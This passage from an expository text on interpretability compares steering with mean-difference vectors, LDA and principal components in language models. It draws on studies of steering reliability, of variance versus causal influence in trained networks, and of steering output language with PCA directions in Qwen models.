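Shrinkage with $\lambda=\tau=4.625$ makes the variances more equal, which lowers $\kappa$ to 2.8 and raises the cosine to 0.90. Pham and colleagues use this to argue that one direction can replace the other when the within-class spread is not extremely uneven. But the spread in language models is often very uneven, and the low cosines Sadeghi and Becker measured at the probing end show that the two directions can remain far apart even after shrinkage.

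### Separation and reliable steering

Steering with the mean difference works much better for some behaviours than for others. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama2-7B-chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality and attitudes. Each question had one answer that matched a behaviour and one that did not. For each dataset, they calculated the mean difference from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

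Steering worked on average, but for about a third of the test questions (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset) it made the intended answer less likely relative to the other one. The effect was larger and more reliable when the two kinds of activation had a high $d'$ along the mean difference. It was also more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions.

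Class overlap in a histogram along the mean difference can therefore be an early sign that steering may fail. An LDA plot is less useful for this, because classes that separate well on the discriminant axis can still overlap along the mean difference. The evidence comes from only one model and multiple-choice questions, and it is a correlation between datasets rather than a test of what makes steering work.

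The reason for the failures is less clear. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same datasets, Braun (2025) suggests that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. But separation along the mean difference can be poor without any nonlinearity, as the running example shows.

A steering vector that works may not be the model's only direction for a behaviour. Braun and colleagues calculated steering vectors as mean differences, using the same questions in seven prompt formats that differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction or examples. The vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others.

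### High variance and low influence

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which can be very different from how much each direction affects the output. Suppose the next layer applies LDA's weights, (0.222, 8), to the activations in the running example. Moving the activations one unit along PC1 changes the result by 1.1, while moving them one unit along PC2 changes it by 7.9. PC1 accounts for 90% of the variance in the activations but only 15% of the variance in the result.

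Lampinen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in trained networks. They gave a small network lists of 32 bits and trained it to compute two properties, each with its own output. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network computed both perfectly on held-out inputs. But a PCA plot of its last hidden layer showed two clusters that matched the easy property, and the hard property had almost no visible effect. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network computed nothing but the easy property.

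To test whether the network used both properties, Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted the mean difference for one property at a time. This could reverse the network's answers about that property without changing its answers about the other, unless the push along the hard property's direction was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard property took a much smaller push, even though that property accounted for much less variance.

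How much variance a property takes up also depends on details of training that have little to do with its role. When the network learned the hard property first, the gap in variance narrowed. Properties that were present in 10% of the inputs also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. Some of this is simple arithmetic. If a property shifts the activations by a distance $\delta$ and is present in a share $p$ of the inputs, it adds

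$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

to the variance. For the same shift, a property present in half the inputs adds 2.8 times as much variance as one present in 10%.

These biases have no simple correction, because they can reverse between network designs. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify the colour, texture and shape of an object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour was the easiest to learn and took up the most variance. In ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, shape took up the most variance even though it was the hardest to learn.

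Low-variance directions also matter when researchers simplify a model by keeping only its leading principal components. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this can remove features the original model needs, a concern prompted by experiments that Friedman and colleagues published in 2023. The variance formula shows why the simplified model could work on familiar data and fail on new data. A property present in 1% of the original texts adds only $0.0099\,\delta^2$ to the variance, so PCA may discard its direction with little visible harm. If half of the new texts have the property, it adds 25 times as much variance, but a simplified model without that direction cannot represent it.

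### Principal components that do steer

Some principal components strongly affect a model's output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used them to switch seven language models between English, Chinese and Spanish. At each layer, Srivastav ran PCA on the activations of translated sentence pairs, kept the first 150 components and chose the one that best separated the two languages.

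In Qwen3.5-2B, a strong push along this component at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same length. A push in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%. The size of the push alone therefore does not explain the change in language.

This is good evidence that a direction found with PCA can control behaviour, but not that the directions with the most variance matter most. Srivastav used the language labels to choose among 150 components, so the chosen component may not be one of the two that a PCA plot shows.

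For Qwen3.5-2B, the chosen component even steered better than the mean difference when both changed the activations by the same amount. It switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, against 11.2% for the mean difference, and Chinese to English in 47.5%, against 25.2%. Sadeghi and Becker's results don't rule this out, because they tested only directions between LDA's axis and the mean difference, and compared them at equal side effects on neutral text rather than at equal changes to the activations.

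A change in the output can also come from damaging the model. Srivastav gave Qwen3.5-2B 200 multiple-choice science questions while steering it towards Chinese. With moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese on 98% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%, largely because some outputs contained no valid answer. With strong steering, it used Chinese on every question, which would look better if only the output language were measured, but it never gave a valid answer.

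Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. Ablation tests this more directly. When Srivastav removed the language component from early and middle layers of Qwen3.5-2B, the share of Chinese characters stayed near its usual 89%. Removing it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the component contributes to the choice of language but may be only part of how the model represents it.

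An ablation that changes nothing is only weak evidence that a model ignores a property, because other directions may carry the same information. In the running example, removing every point's component along the discriminant axis still leaves the class means 1.9 units apart, and a later layer could use that difference.
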